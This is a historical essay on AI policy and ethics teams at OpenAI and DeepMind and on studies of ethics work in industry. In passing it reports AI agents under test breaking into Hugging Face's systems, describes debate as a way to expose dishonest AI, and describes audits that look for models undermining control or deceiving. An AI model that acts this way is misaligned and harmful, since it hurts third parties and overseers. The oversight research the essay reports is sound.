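OpenAI's clearest example of joint work between the two fields is *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which Irving wrote with Amanda Askell, a philosopher on the policy team. They argued that several safety methods depend on people giving good answers, and that researchers trained only in machine learning could not find out whether people do.

Irving and Askell concentrated on debate. Its supporters hope that an honest system can expose a dishonest one's lies, so that a judge can correctly answer a question too hard for the judge alone. But a biased judge may reward arguments that confirm the bias, and the systems will then learn to make such arguments. Irving and Askell suspected that debate might improve the answers of judges above some threshold of quality and worsen the answers of those below it, but they did not know which side most people would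 be on.

AI systems in 2019 could not debate complicated questions in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed replacing the AI debaters with people. Researchers could then study the human judge without waiting for better systems. One person would argue for the true answer and another for a false one, and the researchers would see whether the judge could tell which answer was true.

In an early trial, two debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog, while the judge saw only the rectangles they drew on it. Each debater could reveal one pixel to the judge at the end. The honest debater could challenge the liar about smaller and smaller parts of the picture until a single pixel exposed the lie. Honest debaters usually won, but the judge could also catch liars by asking for many details quickly, because people find it hard to invent them, though an AI system might not.

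OpenAI's researchers also tried debates between experts with a layperson as judge. In one, about theoretical computer science, the judge misunderstood the question, the honest expert did not notice, and the judge believed the liar. In a later debate about quantum computers, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged the debate identified the honest expert. Irving and Askell treated these trials as illustrations rather than data, and there were too few to show that the questions made the difference.

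A good experiment would need a question with a known answer, a believable false alternative and debaters who knew more than the judge. The debaters on the dishonest side would also have to lie well. Otherwise, the honest side would win in the experiment but might still lose when AI systems debated. Irving and Askell worried most about this kind of error because it would make an unsafe method look safe.

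"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" called for social scientists to study whether training makes people better judges, whether people who judge well on one subject also do so on others, and whether groups judge better than individuals. Aligning a very capable system might require tens of thousands of judges to answer millions of questions. OpenAI wrote that it planned to hire social scientists full time, and several of its researchers had helped organise a workshop on the subject at Stanford.

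Irving and Askell also connected safety research with policy. If experiments showed that a method failed, researchers could try another or "intervene on a policy level to slow down dangerous development". Policy staff would then have evidence for asking developers to wait. Even with an ethicist as co-author, the paper mostly dealt with the values of one person at a time. Irving and Askell explained that groups mattered too, but that the problem was already hard enough for an individual.

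### Comparing the author lists

Policy staff led OpenAI's report on GPT-2. The August 2019 version of *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) had eight authors, seven of them at OpenAI. The first four, Irene Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and Askell, worked on policy there, and the list was ordered by contribution. Alec Radford and Jeff Wu were technical staff, and Jasmine Wang's team is unclear. By November the list had grown to 15 authors, nine of them at OpenAI.

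The next table compares this list with those of the safety publications. Its last column includes outsiders, technical staff who worked on other subjects, and people whose team is unclear.

| Publication | Technical safety staff | Policy or ethics staff | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat-racing post, 2016 | Amodei | Clark | None |
| Human preferences, 2017 | Amodei, Christiano, Legg, Leike, Martic | None known | Brown |
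| Preferences and demonstrations, 2018 | Amodei, Irving, Legg, Leike | None known | Ibarz, Pohlen |
| DeepMind's research agenda, 2018 | Legg, Leike, Martic | None known | Everitt, Krueger, Maini |
| Social scientists, 2019 | Irving | Askell | None |
| GPT-2 report, August 2019 | None known | Askell, Brundage, Clark, Solaiman | Herbert-Voss, Radford, Wang, Wu |

No version of the GPT-2 report, including the November one, lists Amodei, Christiano or Irving as an author. The mixed authorship therefore shows that policy staff worked with people who built the model, but it is weaker evidence that they worked with the safety team. Some safety researchers may still have taken part in the release decision without writing the report.

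Author lists record who received credit for a text, but not who managed whom, who gave advice or who could stop a project. Counting only authors would miss, for example, that Christiano and colleagues thanked Clark for reading a draft of the 2017 paper. It would also miss that Irving and Askell thanked both Amodei and Michael Page, OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, for comments, and that Christiano took part in their expert debates.

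### Why policy staff worked with technical teams

Clark required his staff to have technical knowledge because they often joined technical projects such as GPT-2. O'Keefe thought this contact with technical work would make his research better informed. He also wrote that OpenAI gave the policy team enough influence to guide the company on legal problems before they became urgent. He said he was answering in a personal capacity, but he was still an employee and gave no example of a decision the team had changed.

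Access to developers later became a source of conflict at Google DeepMind, as the laboratory is now called. A 90-person team there studied AI's risks and social effects, and in 2026 Google decided to move it to the global affairs division, which handles lobbying. Some members feared that they would see less of the developers' work and so ask the wrong research questions, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Google denied that the move would affect its safety programmes. The team's work included testing models for dangerous knowledge and studying how chatbots affect people, so by then one group was doing both technical and social work.

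Policy and safety researchers at the same company can still mean different things by the same words. In January 2020 Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, raised this problem in O'Keefe's online question session. He saw a "disconnect" between the global coordination that governance researchers discussed and the kind that technical researchers considered necessary for safety. He asked whether O'Keefe agreed, and whether policy researchers read the online forum where technical researchers discussed their work. No answer from O'Keefe appears in the thread.

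Dai did not explain the difference there, but papers from the two laboratories suggest what it could involve. In a 2019 paper on cooperation, Askell and colleagues asked how companies racing each other could avoid cutting back on safety. Leike and colleagues wanted safe systems to cost no more and perform no worse than unsafe ones, so that developers would have little reason to build unsafe ones. If researchers cannot achieve that, developers may have to agree not to build some of the most profitable systems. That agreement would be much harder to reach than a promise to test products properly, which companies could keep while still building systems that nobody knows how to make safe.

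## Testimony of former staff and the teams' later fate

Neither team still exists in its original form. Jack Clark, the first member of OpenAI's policy team, left at the end of 2020, and OpenAI disbanded a later team led by Miles Brundage in October 2024. DeepMind's Ethics and Society unit has no clear end date. In 2026 Google moved a much larger team doing similar work out of DeepMind. Several former staff have since spoken about these companies, but some still had ties to their employer at the time, and OpenAI had just dismissed others.

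### OpenAI's departures in 2020

OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that Dario Amodei, by then its vice-president of research, was leaving to start a new project with "a handful" of colleagues, whom it did not name. Clark was one of them. The project became Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, and Amanda Askell, the philosopher on the policy team, also went to work there.

OpenAI wrote that the new project would probably focus less on products and more on research. Earlier that year it had launched its first commercial product, the online service for GPT-3, and it was now bringing research, products and safety closer together under one executive, Mira Murati. Those who left may have disliked this commercial shift. But Amodei told his colleagues that everyone shared the same goal, and Sam Altman said he looked forward to working with the new company. Both sides had good reasons to part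 politely, so these remarks are poor evidence of whether they had disagreed, and we can't learn Clark's own reasons from them.

### Policy research and lobbying separate

Brundage stayed for almost four more years. He rose from research scientist on the policy team to head of policy research, and then became senior adviser for AGI readiness. In that role he advised OpenAI's executives and board on whether the company and the rest of the world were ready to handle increasingly powerful AI.

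Meanwhile, OpenAI assigned its government relations to other people. The Fortune article *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) describes the main appointments. Anna Makanju, who had been a national security official under President Obama and had worked at Facebook, oversaw the company's first outreach to governments. Chris Lehane, a political operative who had worked for Airbnb, became vice-president of global affairs. Ronnie Chatterji, a former White House adviser, became chief economist.

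In 2018 Clark had done both policy research and public policy work. Separating the two meant that a researcher no longer had to defend the company in public while studying how governments should regulate it, but it also narrowed the range of subjects the researchers covered. According to Meyer, Brundage's job had once included safety testing methods and research on current governance problems, and had narrowed to preparing for AGI. Meyer suggested that losing his economists to Chatterji might have finally made Brundage leave. Meyer was guessing, since Brundage had not replied to Fortune and did not give this as a reason. Brundage may have decided to leave before the economists moved.

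### Why Brundage left

In the post announcing his departure, Brundage gave several reasons for leaving, without ranking them. He did not have time at OpenAI for some of the research he thought most important, and he expected part of it to have more influence if it came from outside the industry. He had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. He also wanted to be less biased, and when he said that AI was advancing quickly, he did not want people to dismiss it as company hype.

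Brundage wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and its staff reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the subjects he cared about. He considered some limits reasonable in a company and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules, but wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much". Meyer reported that OpenAI had placed increasingly restrictive limits on Brundage's research, which goes a little further than Brundage's own account. He may have found the constraints too much because the rules became stricter, or because he wanted to write about more sensitive subjects.

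Meyer mentioned another dispute over published research, in which Altman had criticised Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. If a board member could get into trouble this way, staff had more reason to be careful.

Brundage was on good terms with OpenAI when he wrote his post, and he had reasons to be gentle. He was still an employee, with two days left, and he thanked Altman, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and other colleagues for comments on drafts. OpenAI had also offered his next project money, free use of its models and early access to new ones, and had promised not to review what he published. He had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or appear to.

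He nevertheless wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. He softened this by adding that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute it, and that a company could be unready now but still on course to be ready in time. In March 2025 he publicly accused OpenAI of rewriting the history of GPT-2. He was therefore able to criticise the company after leaving, at least on matters that were already public.

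Others who left in 2024 were harsher. Jan Leike, who had moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, said that safety culture and processes had "taken a back seat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, a competitor, which gave him an interest in how the two companies compared. By August about half of OpenAI's safety staff had left, according to Meyer. They were mostly technical researchers, and their complaints were about how much attention safety received, while Brundage's were mainly about what a policy researcher can do and say while working for a company.

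### What Brundage credited the teams with

Brundage wrote that his teams had started OpenAI's external red teaming programme, in which the company commissions outsiders to try to make a model misbehave. He wrote that they had also driven the company's first several system cards, which are documents published with a model that describe such tests, the risks they revealed and what the company did about them.

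Brundage's claim is the best evidence that OpenAI's policy researchers changed how the company released products. His 2018 report on malicious uses of AI had recommended red teaming, and his teams then made it routine at the company. He was praising his own teams, and he named no model that OpenAI had changed or delayed as a result. But several colleagues had read drafts of the claim, and the system cards are public.

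Outside assessment also outlasted the teams. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes it as a way to check the company's safety claims and protect against blind spots.

OpenAI disbanded AGI Readiness when Brundage left. The team's economists, whom Pamela Mishkin had led, moved under Chatterji. OpenAI distributed the rest of the staff among other teams, and Brundage worked with Josh Achiam to transfer some projects to a new team, Mission Alignment. Spreading policy researchers across a company may bring them closer to the projects they study, but it also leaves them without a manager whose main job is to advise the board on readiness. It is unclear who took over that task.

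Brundage still recommended OpenAI as a place to work. He thought policy research was more likely than safety or security work to be better done outside a company, but that companies also needed some people inside to push for good policies. This was a more limited case for having policy researchers in a laboratory than the one Clark made in 2019. Brundage expected to know less about the newest systems, but thought enough was public to show how urgent the problem was.

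### The unclear end of Ethics and Society

DeepMind continued to work under the Ethics and Society name into 2019. It seems to have stopped using the name after that, but the date is unclear, and it may have absorbed the unit into other teams without formally closing it.

Later biographies of Verity Harding, one of the two leaders of DeepMind's unit, describe it in different ways. The University of Cambridge calls it the "research and ethics unit" that she co-founded in 2017. The university's November 2023 interview, *What are the geopolitical implications of AI?*, calls it DeepMind's "policy and ethics team". The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Verity Harding* credits her with co-founding "policy, ethics and socio-technical teams". The plural may mean that the unit's work spread to several teams, or it may include teams that were always separate.

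The Cambridge biography helps clarify whether Harding came from Google or from DeepMind's policy staff, which reporters disagreed about in 2017. She had been head of security policy for Google in Europe, working on subjects such as online extremism and encryption, and became DeepMind's first global head of public policy. She spent ten years at Alphabet. One of the founders of DeepMind's ethics research therefore also represented the company to governments, though the biographies don't show whether she did both jobs at the same time.

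By late 2023 Harding had left to direct Cambridge's AI and Geopolitics Project. She also runs a consultancy that advises chief executives on AI. Her book *AI Needs You* looks for lessons in the space race, IVF and the internet, and Pembroke College's *Why AI Needs You* quotes her as saying that AI is "too important just to be left to the AI community alone". That view is consistent with the unit's spending on citizens' juries and public lectures, but it does not show how much DeepMind's engineers listened to her staff.

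Mustafa Suleyman, who set up Ethics and Society, moved from DeepMind to Google at the end of 2019, leaving the unit without its most senior supporter. He later co-founded the start-up Inflection AI and joined Microsoft in 2024 to run its consumer AI business. In *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book written with Michael Bhaskar, he recalled trying to give DeepMind a more independent structure within Google. People who spoke to Reuters in 2025 described the same effort, so there is good evidence that it happened. However, it concerned the whole company, and Ethics and Society had never had that kind of independence.

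### Google moves its responsibility staff twice

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and renamed the laboratory Google DeepMind. In April 2024 it brought more of this work into the laboratory, announcing in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in its research division would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility staff had gone to a central Trust and Safety team.

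Google moved staff closer to the models in 2024, but its later transfer of the 90-person AI responsibility team to global affairs did the opposite. Google planned the transfer for early September 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Blueprint for Free Speech, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that some members who feared losing access to developers asked to join research teams that were staying, and that Google refused. Google said the change would bring its responsibility teams "closer together".

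The Journal saw an internal email and message-board discussions, so the staff's worries date from the time of the move. The messages do not show how many of the 90 shared these worries, or whether the feared loss of access happened. But the team now belongs to the same division as Google's lobbyists. Some research teams remain at Google DeepMind, but it is unclear how much ethics and governance research they do.

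DeepMind was losing some of its independence at the same time. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Three engineers, speaking anonymously, told Fortune (2026) that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in California and that the lab was being "somewhat absorbed" into the company. A Google spokesperson described Hassabis's new role as an expanded one. If the engineers are right, any promise that depended on DeepMind's managers running the lab is now weaker.

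### OpenAI's Strategic Futures team

In July 2026, OpenAI created a new policy research team called Strategic Futures, led by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) describes him as a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) describes him as a vocal critic of both the AI industry and the government.

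Ball described the team's job in *That Untravell'd World*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. The job covers catastrophic risks, AI that improves itself, effects on jobs, and relations between laboratories, governments and society. The team works on proposals for legislation and on internal governance, the rules by which OpenAI makes its own decisions. Ball believes that the laboratories will shape some of the most important decisions about AI, and that he could not develop his ideas about this further from outside. He wrote that the team would work closely with technical staff, lawyers and the company's leaders, but did not mention any power to stop or delay a project.

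The team's main subject is the concentration of power. In August, Ball (2026) argued in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, the first post on the team's blog, that rulers have always depended on large numbers of people, including soldiers and police to enforce their orders and workers to pay taxes. If machines could do the enforcing and data centres could produce the revenue, a government might no longer need the public's consent, even if it still held elections. Ball wants a balance in which no person, company or government can dominate the others. He does not favour spreading power as widely as possible, because then any malicious individual could do great harm.

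OpenAI's 2018 Charter promised to avoid uses of AI that would "unduly concentrate power", so the subject fits the company's stated mission. It is also awkward for OpenAI, which could gain a great deal of power itself. Ball wrote that no one company or oligopoly should control the economy. Another of his principles is that collective action against AI's dangers should be as narrow and modest as possible, which would also suit a company that wants few rules.

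Before starting at OpenAI, Ball addressed Brundage's problem. He wrote that nobody at the company would approve or edit his newsletter, his posts on X or his forthcoming book, and that he would have refused the job otherwise. He listed exceptions for lawsuits, product plans and other confidential matters, which are broad because much of an employee's inside knowledge is confidential. The promise also covers only his personal writing. OpenAI says the team's blog posts express their authors' views and not the company's, but this does not show whether anyone reviews the posts first. Ball described these terms before his first day, so his account is evidence of what he and OpenAI agreed, but not yet of how the company behaves when he disagrees with it.

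It is unclear which department the team belongs to. Ball and Dina both said that he reports to Kwon, the chief strategy officer. But OpenAI's job advertisement *Program Manager, Strategic Futures*, which compares the team to an internal think tank, lists the post under Global Affairs, the department Lehane runs. This may be only a label on a recruitment page. If the team does belong to Global Affairs, OpenAI has put its policy researchers and its lobbyists under the same management, as Google did in September.

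Curi (2026), in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, reported that Global Affairs had added three people to work on state policy. Jessica Schumer, who came from Amazon, covers the Northeast. Caulder Harvill-Childs, from Meta, covers the Southeast, and Thomas MacLellan handles state policy on cyber defence. Lehane's plan is for large states to adopt similar laws that would together work as a national standard, since Congress has struggled to pass one. Curi reported that OpenAI had already influenced AI transparency laws in California and New York.

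### The dismissals of October 2026

The most serious recent dispute about staff who deal with outsiders involved OpenAI's safety team. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the language software company. OpenAI asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate. In early October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of the safety team, two of whom had worked on the company's own investigation.

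Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported both sides of the dispute. OpenAI said the three dismissed staff had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specific reasons and did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face.

Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI, said the company told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that the IT staff had not removed it when she asked them to after she no longer needed it. A Jasmine Wang also co-wrote the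 2019 report on GPT-2, and may be the same person. The third was Mikita Balesni, who had worked on the investigation with Korbak.

On 8 October the three published a joint letter. They denied leaking concerns to a news site about whether OpenAI could monitor its newest model, Astra, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They wrote that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture" of the company, and feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with METR or to limit what outside auditors could see.

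The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI could consider something Korbak told METR a breach of its information rules, while he considered it part of his job. Outsiders can't tell which description is fairer without the evidence. The former employees had reputations to defend, and OpenAI had reasons to avoid suggesting that it punished people for helping an investigator. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company stood by its decision. Whoever is right, colleagues who work with outside investigators did not learn exactly what to avoid.

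### Outside assessors

Altman had promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Existing arrangements were more restrictive. METR (2026) had disclosed in June that it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. An outside evaluator could therefore face the same kind of review that Brundage had found too constraining.

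OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The former employees' worst fear, that OpenAI would drop METR, had not come true, but their fear of limited access had more basis. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thought interviews mattered because employees can point out what an assessor has missed.

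The published terms differ between the organisations. Under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the methods people use to control them. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can learn what it could not examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

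OpenAI told its critics that the industry had no standards for such assessments yet and that it expected to deepen the assessments over time. It also said that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of organisations and credited OpenAI for acting voluntarily, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge.

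DeepMind's health reviewers, who examined a hospital app, could speak freely. OpenAI's assessors accept more restrictions on whom they can talk to in exchange for studying models that the public cannot use.

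## Studies of ethics and policy work across technology companies

Brundage, Leike and the staff whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 all spoke publicly under their own names, whereas researchers who study several companies usually promise anonymity. Anonymity lets employees talk more freely about their managers, but readers can't tell which company they mean. This makes the findings hard to apply to one laboratory, and their relevance depends heavily on the size and type of the companies in each sample.

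### People who "own" ethics

Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed 17 people who were responsible for ethics at well-known technology companies or had made it a personal mission. They called them "ethics owners" because, in corporate jargon, an employee who oversees a project across several departments "owns" it. Fifteen were team leaders or senior staff, and two were outspoken employees who supervised nobody. The article appeared in summer 2019, so it describes the period when DeepMind and OpenAI were building their first teams.

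All 17 participants worked, or had worked, for companies with more than 1,000 employees and a headquarters or sizeable office in California. OpenAI had about 100 staff that September, so it was too small to qualify. DeepMind's parent company fits the description, but DeepMind itself was in London, and there is no evidence that anyone from Ethics and Society took part.

The ethics owners said that their jobs existed mainly because of outside pressure. They struggled to say how their companies defined ethics, or which department it belonged to, since the legal, policy, research and product teams all did related work. Metcalf and colleagues argued that the owners also had to work within three beliefs common in the industry:

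- Meritocracy: the most able people succeed, so successful engineers must also be good judges of ethical problems.
- Technological solutionism: technology can solve social problems, so companies look for checklists and software that will "solve" ethics.
- Market fundamentalism: the market rewards the best products, so ethics must not cost the company much. One interviewee said that ethics never makes money but can save a lot of it.

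They saw two dangers in this. One was that companies would follow ethical procedures and still get used to failure, as NASA's engineers did before the Challenger disaster, when reasonable risk procedures led them to accept repeated warning signs as normal. The other was that companies would copy one another from incomplete information. Scandals become public, but companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so others seldom learn from those decisions. OpenAI's announcement that it was withholding GPT-2 was an exception.

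The term "technological solutionism" fits the two laboratories' policy and ethics staff less well. Askell and colleagues wrote about agreements between companies, and Gabriel argued that engineers would still have to make moral choices even if a system learned its values from people.

### Launches, targets and reorganisations

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people. Twenty-one were mainly current or former ethics staff, and the other four worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. The researchers also spent about 40 hours in 2022 at talks, conferences and webinars. They had contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The sample may therefore leave out staff at the most restrictive employers.

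Most interviewees said that their colleagues liked the idea of ethics, but that senior managers gave them little authority or money. Ali and colleagues identified three main obstacles, and called the interviewees "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to win support person by person.

Product managers controlled the launch schedule and often consulted ethics staff only after engineers had trained a model, when changes could cause delays. One interviewee rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product.

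Companies also judged employees by numbers such as revenue and monthly users. When ethics staff gave engineers software for comparing a model's performance across groups of people, the engineers asked whether the target was 80% or 85%, and often there was no agreed answer. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restricting it, but he never saw evidence that strong.

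The third obstacle is frequent reorganisation. The same intern, for example, had three bosses in three months. Ethics staff without formal authority depend on personal relationships, so they lose more than most employees when a company rearranges its teams.

As a result, individuals took the risks. One man who had started the ethics work at his company left because he expected to end up as a whistleblower without protection. Interviewees thought that people from marginalised backgrounds felt this pressure most. Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew at large companies whether they had heard of a responsible AI team where they worked. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of such a team.

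The companies in this study had about 6,000 employees or more, which rules out OpenAI. Google was large enough, and one of the researchers worked there, but the paper does not name the interviewees' employers. The finding about launches also has little bearing on the first teams, because OpenAI had no commercial product before 2020 and DeepMind reportedly kept Ethics and Society out of product development. The finding about reorganisations is more relevant to their successors, since OpenAI dispersed Brundage's staff in 2024 and Google moved its responsibility teams twice.

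Such moves may be ordinary management. In *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025), an interview study of disability inclusion at organisations that make AI products, one participant said that technology companies swing between central and distributed responsibility for reviews. A safety analyst in the same study no longer knew whom to ask about accessibility, because a reorganisation and layoffs had affected the people the analyst would have named. Reorganisations and layoffs can therefore weaken this work even when the company doesn't intend it.

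### Six years of research on company practice

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who build or oversee AI at companies. The studies show that employees have become more aware of ethical problems, that ethics work has become more professional and routine, and that more companies use guidelines and testing software. But staff still lack training, and support from their organisations is uneven. Ali and colleagues' interviewees were therefore not unusual in feeling poorly supported.

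The review offers less evidence on what would help. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies. Only two ran controlled experiments, and only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work. Interviews can show what employees think is stopping them, but not what a better-supported team would have changed. Five of the nine reviewers worked at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written studies of this kind themselves.

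Only two of the 161 studies date from 2019, compared with 49 from 2024, so researchers were mostly describing companies after the first teams at DeepMind and OpenAI had changed or broken up.

*Organization Matters* (2025), one of the newer studies, draws on the experiences of people who do red teaming, a practice that Brundage's teams started at OpenAI. It found that resources, the division of tasks and competing priorities all affected how well the testing worked. It also noted that companies have reason to keep the results private, because they may damage the companies' reputations. A company's statement that it does red teaming is therefore weak evidence of safety unless outsiders also know how much time and authority the testers had.

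### What AI companies publish

Counting papers avoids the problem of anonymity, because authors list their employers. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with six American universities. They chose and sorted the papers in four steps:

1. They searched a public database for papers from January 2020 to March 2025 with terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in the title or abstract. They added research from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites, which brought the total to 9,439 papers.
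2. They kept papers that also contained a word such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "governance", which removed about half.
3. An OpenAI language model checked whether each remaining paper was really about safety or reliability. This left 1,178 papers, 383 from companies and 795 from universities.
4. A language model assigned each paper to one of eight categories, using only its title and abstract. The categories included alignment, testing and evaluation, ethics and bias, and policy and governance.

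Most of the analysis divided credit for each paper by authorship. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, for example, OpenAI received credit for half a paper.

By this measure, 16% of the companies' papers on generative AI were about safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. They published little on policy and governance or on the effects of products already in use. Research on ethics and bias was much more prominent at universities.

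Strauss and colleagues then searched all the generative AI papers for words linked to eight high-risk subjects. The table gives each count and its share of the group's generative AI papers.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
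| Audits, standards and disclosure | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

They reported that these subjects made up only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers, and concluded that companies severely neglected them. The percentages are low partly because they are shares of all generative AI research, including work on making models faster or more capable. The comparison with universities is more informative. Companies wrote about medicine and misinformation at roughly a third of the universities' rate, but about accuracy at twice the rate. Hardly anyone in either group studied copyright, and no papers on behaviour covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

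Companies published few papers on misinformation, although it was one of OpenAI's main worries about GPT-2 in 2019. Strauss and colleagues thought that OpenAI had since moved towards profitable applications and catastrophic future risks. They blamed commercial incentives and a philosophy that treats the model itself as the main danger. Their counts can't show how much each contributed, or whether a company studied a subject privately or not at all. Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite a *Financial Times* report that it was slowing publication to protect its competitive position.

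Strauss and colleagues' sample includes both laboratories, but it mostly misses their first policy and ethics teams because it starts in January 2020. It also combines DeepMind with the rest of Google. The study excluded system cards, which Brundage considered one of his teams' main achievements, and its search terms would miss papers about AI in general, probably including Gabriel's paper on values.

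### Does ethics work delay regulation?

Critics often accuse company ethics programmes of ethics washing, meaning ethics work that improves a company's image or wards off regulation without changing its conduct. *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) credits the phrase to Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge in May 2018. Critics who make the accusation usually claim that ethics work delays regulation, that company money shapes what researchers study, and that ethics staff have no power. Each claim needs different evidence, and one could be true of a company without the others.

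Wagner argued that governments which could not or would not regulate technology were treating ethics as an easier option. The European Commission, for example, planned to base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asked why the Commission did not simply call for technology companies to respect those rights, which people can enforce in court, unlike guidelines.

Wagner's example of a company was DeepMind. He described a conference panel at which a member of its ethics team repeatedly said how ethically the company behaved, but blamed the British government for the unlawful sharing of 1.6 million patients' records in the Royal Free case. He did not name or quote her, so readers have only his summary. In it, an ethicist defends her employer, which is a problem if she is supposed to be examining the company. The story does not show that ethics work delayed regulation,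 because the Information Commissioner had ruled on the case three months before Ethics and Society opened.

In *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019), Rodrigo Ochigame, who spent 14 months in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, accused companies more broadly of promoting "ethical AI" to avoid bans. He distinguished between no regulation, mild regulation that requires technical adjustments, and laws that restrict or ban a technology, and argued that companies could accept the first two. When several American cities banned facial recognition, for instance, Microsoft lobbied elsewhere for laws that would require tests for bias.

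Ochigame's main evidence came from the Partnership on AI, to which both laboratories belonged. In late 2018 its staff drafted a statement on a California law that would replace cash bail with wider use of software for deciding whom to jail before trial. Ochigame and his colleagues opposed such software altogether, but the draft treated bias as a technical problem that better data could fix. The final version added that many experts thought nobody should be detained on the software's score alone. He considered this an easy concession for the Partnership's major companies, because none of them sold the software. For the same reason, however, they had little to gain from a weak statement.

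He also reported that Joichi Ito, the Media Lab's director, met in January 2019 with Mustafa Suleyman, who had set up DeepMind's Ethics and Society unit and co-chaired the Partnership at its founding. According to Ochigame, the two discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing", though they said their original intentions had been nobler. Suleyman did not respond to The Intercept's requests for comment. If the account is accurate, Suleyman shared the critics' worry, although he was talking about the industry and not specifically about his own unit.

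Metcalf and colleagues wrote that people at ethics events in Silicon Valley routinely described ethics as self-regulation that would stave off government rules. In *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (Times Higher Education, 2019), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger accused companies of paying for academic debates to stall real regulation. These accounts are good evidence that some people in the industry hoped to avoid regulation. Showing that they succeeded would require identifying a law that would otherwise have passed sooner, and none of these sources does so.

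Many ethics staff would also welcome regulation. Ali and colleagues' interviewees agreed that it would make senior managers take ethics work seriously, especially if it came with fines, though some worried about rules that treated every company alike. At OpenAI, Clark co-wrote a proposal for licensed private regulators. This goes further than a voluntary promise, though Ochigame could answer that it is the milder sort of regulation companies prefer.

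Wagner himself accepted that many people who work on technology ethics think hard about it. He proposed six tests for telling serious programmes from empty ones:

- Outsiders take part early and regularly.
- An independent body can oversee the work.
- The organisation explains how and why it makes decisions.
- It has a stable list of standards and can justify choosing them.
- Ethics does not replace human rights.
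- The organisation says how its promises relate to the law, and what happens when they conflict.

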